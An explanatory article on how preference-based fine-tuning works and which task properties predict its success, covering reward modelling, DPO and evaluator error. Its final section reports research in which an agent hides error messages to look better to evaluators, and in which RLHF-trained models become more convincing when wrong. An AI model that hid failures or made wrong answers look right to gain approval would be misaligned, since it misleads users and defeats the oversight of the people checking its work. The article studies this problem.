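# Which task properties predict whether preference-based fine-tuning works

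## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what counts as success

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant. Much of what people want from an assistant, such as tact, clarity and the right amount of detail, is hard to write down as a rule, but picking the better of two drafts is usually easier than writing the ideal one. The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

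Training models on human preferences predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on non-experts' choices between video clips a second or two long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labelers preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model with 175 billion.

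Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program such as a unit test scores the model's answers. Preference training has worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. Explaining why requires some definitions, because "worked" has at least three meanings.

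### From one comparison to a reward

A prompt is the text a model receives. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a label showing which one the evaluator preferred.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a real pair of answers as its running example. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma." The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The evaluator chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more hedged. The label records only that choice, so we can't tell which of these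 qualities led to it.

To turn many such choices into a score, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much as chess ratings do:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of output A, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the evaluator should pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 in 100.

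Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A comparison between two wrong answers still produces a winner, so a high reward means that an answer is better than the alternatives evaluators saw, but not necessarily good.

The next step in RLHF is to fit a reward model. Developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to score the outputs evaluators chose above the ones they rejected. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.31 if the chosen output scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are swapped.

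Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This assumption accounts for random mistakes but not consistent ones. If evaluators always favor the longer answer, the reward model will learn to reward length, and its fit to their choices will still look excellent.

### From a reward to a new policy

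The policy then trains to score well on the reward model without straying too far from where it started. Written out, the objective is to maximize

average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an output, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over outputs that π produces, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability on outputs that were unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

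The usual algorithm for optimizing this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, limiting the size of each update.

The objective also has an exact solution, which is worth knowing because so much follows from it:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective gives a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that distribution.

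Suppose a good answer has reward 1, a bad one has reward 0, and β is 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1. If the reference model gives a good answer half the time, the good answers have weight 0.5 × 7.39 ≈ 3.69 and the bad ones 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Good answers therefore make up 3.69 out of 4.19, or about 88%, of the total weight. If the reference model gives a good answer only 1% of the time, the weights are 0.074 and 0.99, and good answers make up about 7% of the total.

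The reward and the penalty are the same in both cases, and the evaluator could be perfect in both, but one model gains 38 percentage points and the other gains 6. Training multiplies the odds of a good answer by 7.39 for both models, so a good answer that was very unlikely before training is still fairly unlikely afterward. The optimizer stops there because raising the rare answer to 88% would add about 0.87 to the average reward but about 1.85 to the drift penalty.

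A smaller β weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model. At 0.25 the rare answer's probability would rise to about 36%, and at 0.1 to over 99%. But the multiplier applies to any answer the reward model scores highly, including wrong answers it overrates. Training can therefore lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. The formula also describes the end point of perfect training. A real run has to find good outputs by sampling, and an output with probability zero under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

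### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution can run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the Z terms cancel. What remains contains no reward model at all. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains the policy on each pair with the loss

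−log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

where A is the chosen output and B the rejected one. The loss falls as the policy raises A, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises B. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates.

With the earlier numbers, when the good answer (A) goes from 50% to 88% and the bad answer (B) from 50% to 12%, the expression inside σ equals 1, the reward gap we started with. It also equals 1 when A goes from 1% to 7% and B from 99% to 93%. The DPO loss is therefore the same for a model that answers well 88% of the time and one that does so 7% of the time, because it measures change from the starting point. Since only the gap counts, the loss can fall even while the good answer becomes less likely.

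Standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs collected in advance. RLHF with PPO is online, because the reward model scores fresh outputs from the current policy at every step. DPO can also be run online, with new pairs drawn during training. The difference between offline and online training matters because, as the policy changes, it makes mistakes the old pairs don't cover. In their robot and game experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback online kept the agent from exploiting weak spots in the learned reward.

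In theory, RLHF and DPO reach the same result if data are unlimited and the models are flexible enough to represent both the true reward and the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when those conditions fail. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the policy model is too limited to represent the best policy, but DPO can do better when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward. The paper also constructs a task, with a true reward that depends on only a few features, where RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. Lambert judges DPO to be slightly behind online reinforcement learning in practice and thinks the data usually matter more than the algorithm. That makes it somewhat safer to compare results across tasks, though when two tasks used different methods, some of the gap between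 them may come from the methods.

### Three rewards and the links between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards that we have so far treated as one. The true reward is what we want from the output, such as a correct program. The evaluator's reward is how a particular person, usually short of time, judges the output. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training uses, which developers build to imitate the evaluator.

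Their programming experiment shows all three. The true reward was 1 if a program passed every test in the benchmark, which had an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit. The evaluators were students who had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers made the proxy reward 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. The proxy's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and the true reward was 0.49. The proxy therefore imitated the evaluators about as well as could be expected, and imitating them more closely would have done little to bring it closer to the true reward.

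The evaluator's reward diverges from the true reward when people miss errors, run out of time, or respond to confidence and length. The Bradley-Terry model gives rough estimates of the effect. Suppose β is still 0.5 and the model starts out right half the time. An evaluator who picks the right answer over a wrong one in 73% of comparisons gives the reward gap of 1 used above, and the ideal policy is then right 88% of the time. If the evaluator picks the right answer in 60% of comparisons, the gap is about 0.4 and the policy ends at about 69%. At 40%, the gap is negative and training lowers the model's accuracy to about 31%. Collecting more comparisons from that last evaluator only makes the reward model learn the wrong ranking more reliably.

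The proxy can differ from the evaluator's reward for ordinary machine-learning reasons, such as too few comparisons or a reward model that is too small. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, and Shi and colleagues cite this as a case where the two models could differ in what they can represent.

The last link is between the proxy reward and the trained policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of the whole procedure, which is that raising the average reward under a good proxy should also raise the average true reward. This can fail because training pushes the policy toward outputs where the proxy and true rewards disagree. It can also fail less visibly, when the policy hardly ever produces a good output and so gives the reward little to reinforce.

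### What counts as success

Success is defined differently for each of the three rewards. A training run can raise the proxy score, approval (how often evaluators accept an output or prefer it to another), or true quality.

A higher proxy score is the weakest evidence of success, because the optimizer is designed to raise it. If the score doesn't rise, that suggests a bug or a very hard task. Evaluators' approval is better evidence. Most published results report it, usually as a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer the new model's output to another model's.

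From here on, preference-based fine-tuning succeeds on a task if the trained policy earns more true reward than the reference model, as judged by something more accurate than the training signal, such as a full set of tests, a known answer, or experts with time to check.

Win rates alone can't show whether preference-based fine-tuning has worked, because people may approve of more answers without more of them being correct. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the results. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the question-answering task and by 14.3 points in programming. All three would count as successes if judged by approval alone, but correctness barely changed. The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had limited time, so the size of the gap between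 approval and correctness may differ in other settings.

A win rate also depends on the model it is measured against. Labelers preferred the largest model of Ouyang and colleagues to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt about 71% of the time. Neither figure measures the share of answers that were good. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had trained the model toward the preferences of a specific group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves, although labelers who had produced no training data preferred its answers at about the same rate.

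Other measurements from that project show that a single win rate can obscure uneven results. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, the fine-tuned models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But preference training at first made the model worse on several standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and the researchers had to mix in some of the original pretraining objective to recover most of the lost performance.

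For some tasks, though, approval and quality are nearly the same. Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish with a question about who is president, which has a right answer. It's hard to say what would make one poem better apart from readers preferring it, so a win rate is decent evidence of quality if the evaluators resemble the eventual readers. This can make comparisons between tasks misleading. Preference training may look strongest on matters of style partly because, for those tasks, the training signal and the measure of success are both people's preferences.

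The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that hide the true reward during training and then use it to evaluate the result. Christiano and colleagues did this with games and simulated robots that had a built-in score. Their agents learned only from human comparisons, but on some tasks they scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, probably because human judgments gave more useful guidance during training. Agents can sometimes learn better from an imperfect signal than from the exact one, which is a good reason to measure the result rather than infer it from the quality of the signal.

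### Four properties of a task

Four properties might predict where this kind of success will appear, and each enters the machinery at a different place.

Evaluator expertise is how reliably the person or model making the comparisons can recognize the better output, and it affects how closely the evaluator's reward matches the true reward. Checkability is how easily and reliably a given evaluator or program can tell a good output from a bad one. A task can be far beyond an evaluator's own ability and still be easy to check, as a completed sudoku is. Output entropy is how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. Together with how much those outputs differ in quality, it determines whether training has good answers to promote, as in the contrast between starting at 50% and starting at 1%. Reasoning horizon is the number of dependent steps that must go right before anyone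 can judge the output a success.

These properties depend on the person and the model as well as the task. Proofreading a contract is easier for a lawyer than for a student with ten minutes, and a stronger model may only have to choose between two answers to a problem where a weaker one would be guessing among a thousand.

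## Evaluator expertise: accuracy, agreement and shared error

Expertise here means how often an evaluator picks the output with the higher true reward under the conditions in which they judge, whatever their credentials. A professor of medicine who skims two long answers in thirty seconds may be less expert in this sense than a nurse with ten minutes and a search engine.

Evaluators need relevant knowledge to judge accurately, since someone who can't read Korean can't tell which of two Korean answers is better. Time matters too, which is one reason the students who had ten minutes per program missed bugs that a full set of tests caught. Missing information can limit even an expert. For example, a psychiatrist reading a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user knows nothing about that user beyond the message. Evaluators also respond to incentives, and those paid a fixed amount per comparison earn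 the most by doing the quickest acceptable check. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid their labelers by the hour instead.

Accuracy also depends on the pair being compared. In that project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest labelers on the easiest ones. Because a single accuracy figure is an average, an evaluator can score well overall and still be usually wrong on a particular group of pairs.

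### Random error and shared error

Suppose five evaluators each pick the better output 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

Five mediocre judges together can replace one good judge. Random mistakes also partly cancel when each pair gets only one judgment, because the reward model averages over many similar pairs.

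Random error shrinks the learned reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between a better and a worse output is the log-odds of the evaluator's choice. That is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for an evaluator who is right 70% of the time and log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 for one who is right 90% of the time. Both gaps are positive, so both evaluators move the policy in the right direction, and a smaller β can make up for the noisier evaluator's smaller gap. But establishing which output is better with the same confidence still takes roughly nine times as many comparisons from the 70% evaluator.

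Shared error is much harder to fix than independent error. Suppose evaluators are right 85% of the time on four pairs out of five, but only 10% of the time on the fifth, where the worse answer contains a plausible mistake. Their average accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of five evaluators is right 78% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise that above 80%, because on every fifth pair it makes a wrong verdict more likely. The log-odds of choosing the right answer on those pairs is log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20, so the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer as strongly as it would learn to prefer the right one from evaluators who were right 90% of the time.

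The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose evaluators choose a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 60% of the time, and a longer answer over an equally correct shorter one 75% of the time. The reward is then about 0.41 for correctness and 1.10 for length. If these rewards add, a short correct answer scores 0.69 lower than a long wrong one, and evaluators choose it only a third of the time. Training would then favor long wrong answers over short correct ones, because the evaluators judge correctness noisily but consistently prefer length.

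### Agreement, accuracy and who counts as an expert

Researchers can rarely measure evaluators' accuracy directly, because evaluators are mostly used when the true reward is unavailable. They usually measure agreement instead. Two independent evaluators who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs (both are right on 49% and both wrong on 9%). Shared error can raise agreement, since evaluators who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair, even when the shorter answer is better.

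Comparing evaluators with a more accurate expert is more informative than comparing them with each other. If mistakes are independent, an evaluator with 70% accuracy should agree with an expert with 90% accuracy on 66% of pairs, more often than with an equally accurate colleague. When evaluators agree with each other more than with the expert, either they share an error or the expert is applying a different standard.

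On many tasks, it's unclear what would make a judgment correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators (the people who supply the judgments) might play, and "expert" means something different in each.

Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' standard to more cases than the designers have time for. The expert is whoever best reproduces the designers' verdicts, and the designers can overrule anyone. Under the evidence model, a judgment is evidence about some fact. If the fact is whether a drug dose is safe, the expert is a pharmacologist. If it's whether most people would find a joke offensive, a representative sample of the public is better evidence than a specialist. Under the authority model, annotators settle the question as a small legislature would, and their authority to do so comes from representing the wider population.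 No annotator is more expert than another, though the selection of annotators can still be unfair.

Coyne argues that the choice of model determines both how to check annotators and what the true reward is. Checking annotators against the designers' own answers makes sense under the extension model. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable check if they are extending a standard or tracking a fact, but not if they represent a public that disagrees. An annotator who departs from the designers' view has made an error under the extension model, but may not have made one under the other two.

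### Two attempts to teach summarization

OpenAI researchers encountered what looks like a shared error in an early study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a particular style, either cheerful or vividly descriptive. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough for these style tasks, and people preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

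The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. The labelers preferred summaries from models trained on 60,000 comparisons to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the models had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. The labelers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries.

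The copying models did produce more accurate summaries than models that had learned to imitate human ones. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying models were accurate on 26 and 29, and the imitating models on 8 and 19. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the company had only asked labelers to ensure accuracy, although the written instructions also asked for a useful summary of the important points. Accuracy doesn't obviously explain why labelers preferred the opening three sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that labelers worked quickly by mainly checking for copying, which is very easy to do.

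The agreement figures fit that suspicion. Each judgment was a choice among four outputs, so guessing would give 25%. On Reddit summaries, the paper's authors agreed with each other 61% of the time and the labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time, but authors and labelers agreed only 38% of the time. On cheerful continuations, labelers agreed more with the authors (44%) than with each other (38%), the pattern that independent mistakes would produce. The figures for authors and labelers have a margin of 5 points either way, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive. (The paper's main text gives 46% for authors and labelers on summaries, apparently a slip for the figure between labelers.)

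A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same people, tried again. They defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgment, which makes the project a clear case of the extension model. During paid training, labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, tracked agreement throughout and fired the lowest performers. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

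People preferred the new 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The researchers also checked that their models weren't simply maximizing length or copying.

These labelers weren't specialists. About 70% of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey had no graduate degree. Any expertise they had in judging summaries came largely from training and supervision.

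Supervision may not explain the whole improvement, because Stiennon and colleagues also used models up to nine times larger, collected judgments in batches, and started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. The starting point may have mattered a lot. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this kind of starting point with the original labelers, whole-sentence copying fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news, so changing the starting point was enough to stop most of the copying. It didn't change what the labelers rewarded, though, and on Reddit they still preferred the copying model 80% of the time.

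The later project also allows a rough test of how random the remaining errors were. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right and the labelers' errors were independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%. But two researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time if their errors were also independent. Allowing for the researchers' errors lowers the prediction to 78%. The 73% comes from a different subset of comparisons, so the match is only approximate. Still, the labelers' disagreements with the researchers look mostly like random noise. The test can't detect errors that labelers and researchers shared.

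Random noise would also explain why filtering didn't help, since a judgment that's right more often than not still adds information. Removing the labelers with the lowest agreement brought no improvement, and the reward model did better when low-confidence judgments were included.

### Hiring specialists

Supervision can't easily teach annotators specialist knowledge such as organic chemistry, though it can teach them what a good summary looks like. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA recruited people who already had the knowledge. They required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators produced a dataset of 40,476 pairs, with three to five people judging each pair. Annotators could search the web but couldn't use language models.

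The team trained reward models on this data and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better answer above the worse one. The best scores were 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, roughly 10 points above the best scores in the papers that introduced those benchmarks.

With the same base model, the team's older dataset, HelpSteer2, gave 77.3% and 68.6%, so the new dataset accounts for about five points on each benchmark, or about half of that gain.

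| Training data | Pairs in dataset | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (older) | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

It's hard to attribute even the five points to expertise, because the new dataset is also more than four times larger than the old one and has longer conversations and more varied tasks. The reward model with the best RM-Bench score was trained only on the multilingual pairs, whose annotators had qualified by fluency rather than technical knowledge. Its main advantage was that length influenced it less. Its accuracy fell by 6 points when the wrong answer was longer than the right one instead of equally concise, compared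 with 25 points for the reward model trained on the general, science and code pairs.

The science pairs are better evidence for using specialists, since they did about as well as the general pairs with roughly a quarter of the data. The code pairs did poorly even on code, scoring 65.5% and 54.8% on the code sections of the two benchmarks, below the science pairs on both. Wang and colleagues suspect this was due to their instructions, which asked annotators to value readable comments and good style, while the benchmarks measure only whether the code works. Even an experienced engineer's judgments of style can be a weak signal of correctness.

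The performance of policies trained with these reward models did not match the benchmark results. The reward model from the general, science and code pairs raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. The multilingual one raised it only to 69.8, despite its RM-Bench score. However, each policy was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's data, which may account for some of the difference.

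Wang and colleagues also report very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But they calculated it after keeping only the three judgments per pair that agreed most and discarding pairs where even those three conflicted. The kappa therefore doesn't measure how often specialists disagreed before this filtering.

### When experts disagree

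Experts can disagree a great deal. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session of practicing and discussing their ratings together.

The psychiatrists' reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.087 for how well a reply set boundaries and stated its limits to 0.295 for active listening. The usual guideline counts anything below 0.40 as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.57 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Only replies that might reinforce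 hallucinations caused as much disagreement as those about suicide.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. Expert C gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for boundaries, because they lacked the explicit reminder Expert C required for a good mark, that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the replies that Expert A rated 4 for boundaries, Expert C rated 96% a 2.

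Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts holds, and that more discussion wouldn't help because the psychiatrists understood the task and disagreed about values. Comparisons have a similar problem. If 60% of experts consistently apply one standard and 40% consistently apply the opposite one, the log-odds of the majority choice is 0.41. Experts who all share a standard but apply it correctly only 60% of the time produce the same number. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual preference model assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. A common fix, giving each annotator a single number for how consistently they choose, works for careless annotators but not for careful ones with different values.

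The psychiatrists' figures probably overstate the difficulty for preference training in one respect, because the measure counts differences in strictness as disagreement. A psychiatrist who marks every reply one point lower than a colleague would still choose the same reply from any pair. The study didn't collect comparisons or train a model. It also had no lay group, so it can't show that psychiatrists are less reliable than lay raters.

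Whether psychiatrists' disagreement counts as error depends on the question. Long-term outcomes could in principle show which psychiatrist is right about which replies lead people to seek help. But there may be no correct answer to how firmly an AI should disclaim being a professional, and someone has to decide whose standard the model will follow.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Some annotators don't agree with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which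 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of ratings on prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, so these lapses would not mostly cancel out as random ones would. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

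It's less clear which verdicts were right, because consistent annotators can still be inaccurate. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, and that alone could produce part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out less reliable annotators would improve a reward model. It didn't in the summarization project, but those labelers had been carefully trained on a task with a fairly clear standard, and their errors seem to have been mostly random. Filtering helps more when the less reliable annotators tend to err in the same direction.

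### Experts and laypeople on the same task

The most direct way to test the effect of evaluators' expertise would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same pairs, one with experts' preferences and the other with laypeople's, and compare the true quality of their outputs. Such studies appear to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026.

One suitable dataset is MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs, each with two judgments from people who have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Recent projects have used it for other purposes. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one of the four judgments per pair, picked at random. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of the 227 annotators and gave the less reliable ones less weight in DPO. This worked better than ordinary DPO for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Most annotators were estimated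 to be reliable, with a tail of weaker ones. But the estimates are based on the judgments themselves, so knowledgeable annotators who are in the minority could be mistaken for careless ones. *REALM* (2026) also learns each annotator's reliability, but it trains on direct labels rather than preferences.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) makes the stronger claim that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. But if lay raters' errors were random, enough extra lay judgments should still help, if slowly. So if the claim is right, lay raters probably share their remaining mistakes. Training separately on MultiPref's two groups would be a good way to test this.

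## When evaluators cannot see the error: does training teach models to mislead?

A mistake that evaluators share does more damage once a model trains against it, because training favors high-scoring outputs, including some that evaluators overrate. This has led to a worry that preference training teaches models to mislead people. Evaluators miss some errors, and the proxy reward misses them too because developers build it from evaluators' judgments. The argument is that training then makes these errors more common, since an output with an unnoticed error scores as well as a correct one and may be easier to produce. Evaluators would then approve of more outputs, but no more of them would be correct.

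A model misleads people in this sense if training has made its wrong outputs more convincing, whether or not the model intends to mislead them.

Almost everyone agrees that evaluators miss errors, but it's less obvious that the proxy reward will fail to penalize the same errors, or that training will teach the model to exploit them.

### What the theory supports

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an evaluator who sees only part of what a model did. The evaluator assigns probabilities to what the unseen part might be and tends to choose the output that seems better on average. The setup otherwise favors RLHF, because the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are unlimited comparisons to learn from.

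In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. It has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a second package. Suppose the attempt has a 50% chance of success, and that success adds 10 points while failure subtracts 5. The agent can also use a setting that hides error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one. The evaluator reads only the log. If the second package doesn't appear there, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it and that the agent failed and hid the error.

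| Outcome of trying to install the second package | True reward | Reward as it appears to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 11 | 11 |
| Failure, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Failure, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

The evaluator values a silent log at −2, halfway between the 1 point for not trying and the −5 for a hidden failure. An agent that shows its errors averages 3.5 points, and the evaluator estimates its average correctly. An agent that hides them averages 3, but the evaluator estimates 4.5, so training favors hiding. Training would favor showing errors only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

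Lang and colleagues also prove a general result. For any policy,

average apparent reward − average true reward = average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose no policy has both the highest apparent reward and the highest true reward, and training finds one with the highest apparent reward. Compared with a policy that has the highest true reward, the trained policy has more apparent reward and less true reward. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation," and they call it "overjustification" when a policy gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated.

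Overjustification appears in the same example if the second installation works only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the driver and collect its 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silent logs mean a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4. Training favors a visible attempt, which averages −2.5, because the evaluator can see that the agent isn't hiding a failure.

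This supports the claim that the proxy inherits the evaluator's blind spots. With unlimited data, a reward model learns the apparent reward exactly, and Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem. The theory gives weaker support to the claim that training will exploit those blind spots. It describes the best possible policy for a given reward, but not how close a real training run gets to that policy. It also doesn't establish how often answers look good without being good, and on many tasks the easiest way to produce an answer that looks right is to produce one that is right.

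Knowing what evaluators believe could help. When the researchers built the evaluator's exact beliefs into the reward learning, they obtained the truly best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But they attributed one of these successes to luck, and nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs that precisely.

### Testing the argument on people

Wen and colleagues tested the whole argument with human evaluators. For programming, they used APPS, with the two simplest tests for each problem as the proxy reward. For question answering, they used QuALITY, with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two possible answers to each question and wrote an argument for its choice.

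The researchers trained two question-answering models with PPO, each using a different reward model. The task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments from an earlier experiment. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and collected judgments of the models' outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling evaluators which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for accurate judgments. For example, a correct verdict on question answering paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

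| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column, the false-positive rate, covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators did worse than chance when judging models trained with the task-specific reward.

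In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluator error by 14.4 while correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approvals probably went to wrong programs. With the task-specific question-answering reward, evaluator error rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. If correctness didn't change at all, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 10.8 points, and the share that were correct but rejected rose by about 4.8. Training seems to have made the correct answers less convincing as well.

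Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question-answering settings and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain these results. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

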